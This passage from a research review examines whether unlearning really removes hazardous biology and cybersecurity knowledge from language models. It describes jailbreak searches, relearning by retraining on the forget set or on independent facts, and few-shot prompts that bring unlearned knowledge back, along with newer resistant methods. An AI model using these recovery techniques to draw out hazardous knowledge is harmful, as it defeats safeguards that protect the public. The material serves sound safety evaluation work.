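In a second test, Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks on Yi-34B. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The test covered only one question from each subject. It also has the same limitation as the probes, since a model that can't process a hazardous question will resist many prompts whether or not it holds the answer.

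*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) measures a subtler signal, how fragmented a model's activations are, and reports that it reflects whether the model has the knowledge. Its unlearning experiments cover Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, so they don't establish whether this holds for virology.

### Why a recovered score is ambiguous

Li and colleagues also report evidence that unlearning did not remove the knowledge. They applied their unlearning method to Mistral-7B, the base model behind Zephyr-7B, then trained it further on the cybersecurity forget corpus, and its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. The experiment dates from the first release of the benchmark and the method.

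Because the forget corpus consists of the material the model was supposed to lose, a model with no trace of the knowledge could have learned it again from it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this criticism of unlearning tests in general and recommends that evaluators add as little new information to the model as they can.

The objection is weaker for cybersecurity than it would be for biology. If the corpus answers 10 to 15 per cent of the cybersecurity questions, as *SHRED* estimates, a model that learned all those answers and guessed on the rest would score only 7.5 to 11 points above chance, whereas Zephyr-7B originally scored 19 points above it. But that estimate comes from five questions, and training on a corpus full of code may also rebuild a general skill at reading code.

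*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports a newer biology experiment, in which retraining on 60 samples from the forget set reduced NPO's unlearning effectiveness on Zephyr-7B from 0.74 to 0.37. That measure is 1 minus accuracy, so accuracy rose from 26 to 63 per cent, almost its level before unlearning. By a similar calculation, the gain on the full biology set would be about 470 correct answers, or nearly eight per sample. The samples probably taught some of those answers, but they are unlikely to have taught them all. The paper's own defence limited accuracy after the same retraining to 36 per cent.

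Further training can also raise a score by repairing a damaged model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that collapsed during unlearning and then partly regained its general abilities, which is different from regaining the targeted knowledge. Models unlearned with the methods that looked best before retraining tended to regain the most points. Zephyr-7B scored near chance after unlearning with RMU, then regained almost 28 points with retraining.

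Evaluators can reduce the ambiguity by retraining on text that doesn't contain the test answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) retrained models on general background material and still recovered much of the unlearned knowledge.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to answer the objection that retraining teaches the model the facts again. They apply unlearning to a large set of facts, retrain the model on some of them, and test it only on the others. The facts have to be independent. Learning that yeast can't ferment lactose, for example, doesn't help anyone work out which grain goes into pumpernickel. If retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights, and the retraining would have undone a general tendency to withhold facts about baking.

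They used four sets of questions:

- *Years* asks when events of the twentieth century happened.
- Their version of MMLU keeps loosely related subjects on different sides of the split.
- WMDP-Deduped is their cleaned selection from the hazardous questions.
- *Random Birthdays* pairs made-up names with random years of birth, which the model first has to learn in an extra round of training.

In each case the model retrained on 628 questions and then answered 157 others.

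Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger tested RMU, GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain set) and training on every wrong answer to each question. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5 per cent.

Their recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have gone through the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

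For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because the formula doesn't subtract chance. If the original model scores 60, a model that guesses has a recovery rate of 42 per cent. A rate of 88 per cent then corresponds to an accuracy of about 53, or a retained share of 0.79 after subtracting chance. By either measure, the models still held most of the knowledge.

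Retraining on multiple-choice questions might also teach a model shortcuts for answering them. In the full WMDP biology set, always choosing the longest option scores 42 to 46 per cent, so part of the rise on WMDP-Deduped may reflect such shortcuts. That explanation doesn't work for *Years*, where every option is a year and accuracy also returned close to its original level.

Two controls support the method. Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the random birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2 per cent on the test birthdays, not far above guessing. They also deliberately hid birthdays in a model by updating the first half of its layers to teach it the birthdays, then only the second half to unlearn them. Unlearning reduced its accuracy to 35 per cent, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83. Their study has no equivalent of the first control for WMDP, but researchers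 could now run one on models trained on filtered data.

Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On *Years*, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts. They also retested the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released. Retraining recovered most of the accuracy that model had lost on WMDP-Deduped, so the finding doesn't depend on Deeb and Roger's version of RMU.

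The random birthdays were an exception. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but stayed below 35 per cent for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a short extra round of training are stored more shallowly and are easier to erase. If so, resistance to recovery on invented facts, such as those about TOFU's fictional writers, is weak evidence that virology knowledge would resist recovery too. The result was also sensitive to the makeup of the dataset, since retraining did recover the facts in an earlier version that accidentally listed some names twice, with different birthdays.

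The test is informative mainly when it recovers knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not restore the others, so a low score after retraining doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The test also doesn't work for skills such as reading assembly code, which can't be divided into independent halves, so it can't be used on much of WMDP's cybersecurity section.

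### Newer methods under the same test

Several teams have since used the test to develop methods that pass it. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) extends the procedure. It divides the facts into $k$ parts and considers all $2^k-2$ possible choices of parts for retraining, so the outcome doesn't depend on one favorable split.

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers" that mask knowledge stored elsewhere. Their method, KUnBR, finds the blocks of layers that respond most strongly to the forget set, inserts them into a copy of the original model and unlearns them there, where no cover layer can mask the knowledge.

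Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, locate the weakness in the geometry of the activations. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly shifts the shared directions, and retraining on related text shifts them back. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive the fraction of the change along direction $k$ that retraining reverses:

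$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ the number of retraining steps and $c$ a constant. When retraining has reversed 1 per cent of the change along a minor direction, it has reversed 63 per cent of the change along a direction with a hundred times the variance. The proposed method, MCU, therefore removes the dominant directions from the unlearning objective. It worked best when combined with two earlier techniques, MLP Breaking, which disrupts the outputs of the layer components thought to store facts, and CIR, which filters weight updates.

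The retained shares below use a floor of 25 and the original model's accuracy before any retraining.

| Test | Method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Retained share after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Llama 8B | RMU | 65.6 | 29.9 | 64.9 | 0.98 |
| | KUnBR | 65.6 | 29.2 | 38.8 | 0.34 |
| Guo and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | RMU | 59.2 | 24.8 | 56.7 | 0.93 |
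| | KUnBR | 59.2 | 23.6 | 42.7 | 0.52 |
| Xiao and colleagues, biology | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 0.64 |
| | MCU combination | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 0.04 |
| Xiao and colleagues, cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 0.91 |
| | MCU combination | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 0.20 |

RMU and the newer methods have clearly different scores after retraining, although the usual WMDP results, measured before retraining, make them look about equally good. After KUnBR, retraining can still recover a third to a half of the original margin. It can recover much less after the MCU combination, which lowers the MMLU score by less than a point, whereas RMU lowered it by almost 20 points in the same biology experiment.

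The biology score of 26.4 is very low for a model that has just practised on related material. Models trained on filtered data score about 40 per cent on the full biology set, partly by using the answer options. Xiao and colleagues used a more heavily filtered selection of questions, which may offer fewer shortcuts. If that doesn't explain the low score, their model may still have trouble answering hazardous questions, beyond lacking some of the facts. Each test split also has fewer than 157 questions, so the standard error is more than 3.5 points.

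Sondej and colleagues evaluate RepSelect by the average probability per token of the right answer instead of multiple-choice accuracy. On the biology questions, RepSelect lowered this probability in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.160 to 0.017. Retraining on sentences about the other half of the questions raised it to 0.033, restoring about a ninth of the loss. An attack tailored to RepSelect's mechanism raised it only to 0.023, although the team designed that attack itself.

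Across three models and five datasets, the drop that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best competing method. The ratio is large partly because the competing methods had little effect even before retraining. RMU, for example, had barely lowered the biology probability. A multiple-choice test after retraining would be useful, because Sondej and Yang's earlier method left a model able to recognise answers that it could no longer produce.

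### When users cannot retrain the model

Li and colleagues' reply to the retraining results is that they developed unlearning mainly for models that a company keeps on its own servers, where users can't change the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, but the company can apply unlearning afterward, just before it deploys the model. In this setting, hidden knowledge is harmful only if a prompt can bring it out. Deeb and Roger partly agree, noting that safety may not strictly require removing the knowledge from the weights.

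The reply supports the claim that users of a hosted model can't obtain the hazardous knowledge, provided the company has tested this with varied and hostile prompts, but not the claim that the knowledge is gone. If the knowledge is only unexpressed, unlearning loses its promised advantage against jailbreaks, and the company has to keep searching for prompts that draw the knowledge out, as it would with a filter or refusal training.

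Prompts alone sometimes bring the knowledge back. Sondej and colleagues placed five other solved questions before each biology question they gave Llama 3.1 8B. After NPO, this raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.139 to 0.511, almost the same as the original model's 0.517 with the same prompt. After RMU it rose from 0.205 to 0.294, and after RepSelect only from 0.000 to 0.001. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) likewise recovers unlearned facts without supplying new knowledge, and finds that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recover them more easily than direct ones. Users could therefore recover a great deal of knowledge from a hosted model treated with NPO, even without access to its weights.

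The reply doesn't cover models whose weights anyone can download. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "does not mitigate risks from open-source models". Unlearning may still prevent misuse of such a model as released, but a claim that the hazardous knowledge will stay out of reach needs evidence from retraining the model.
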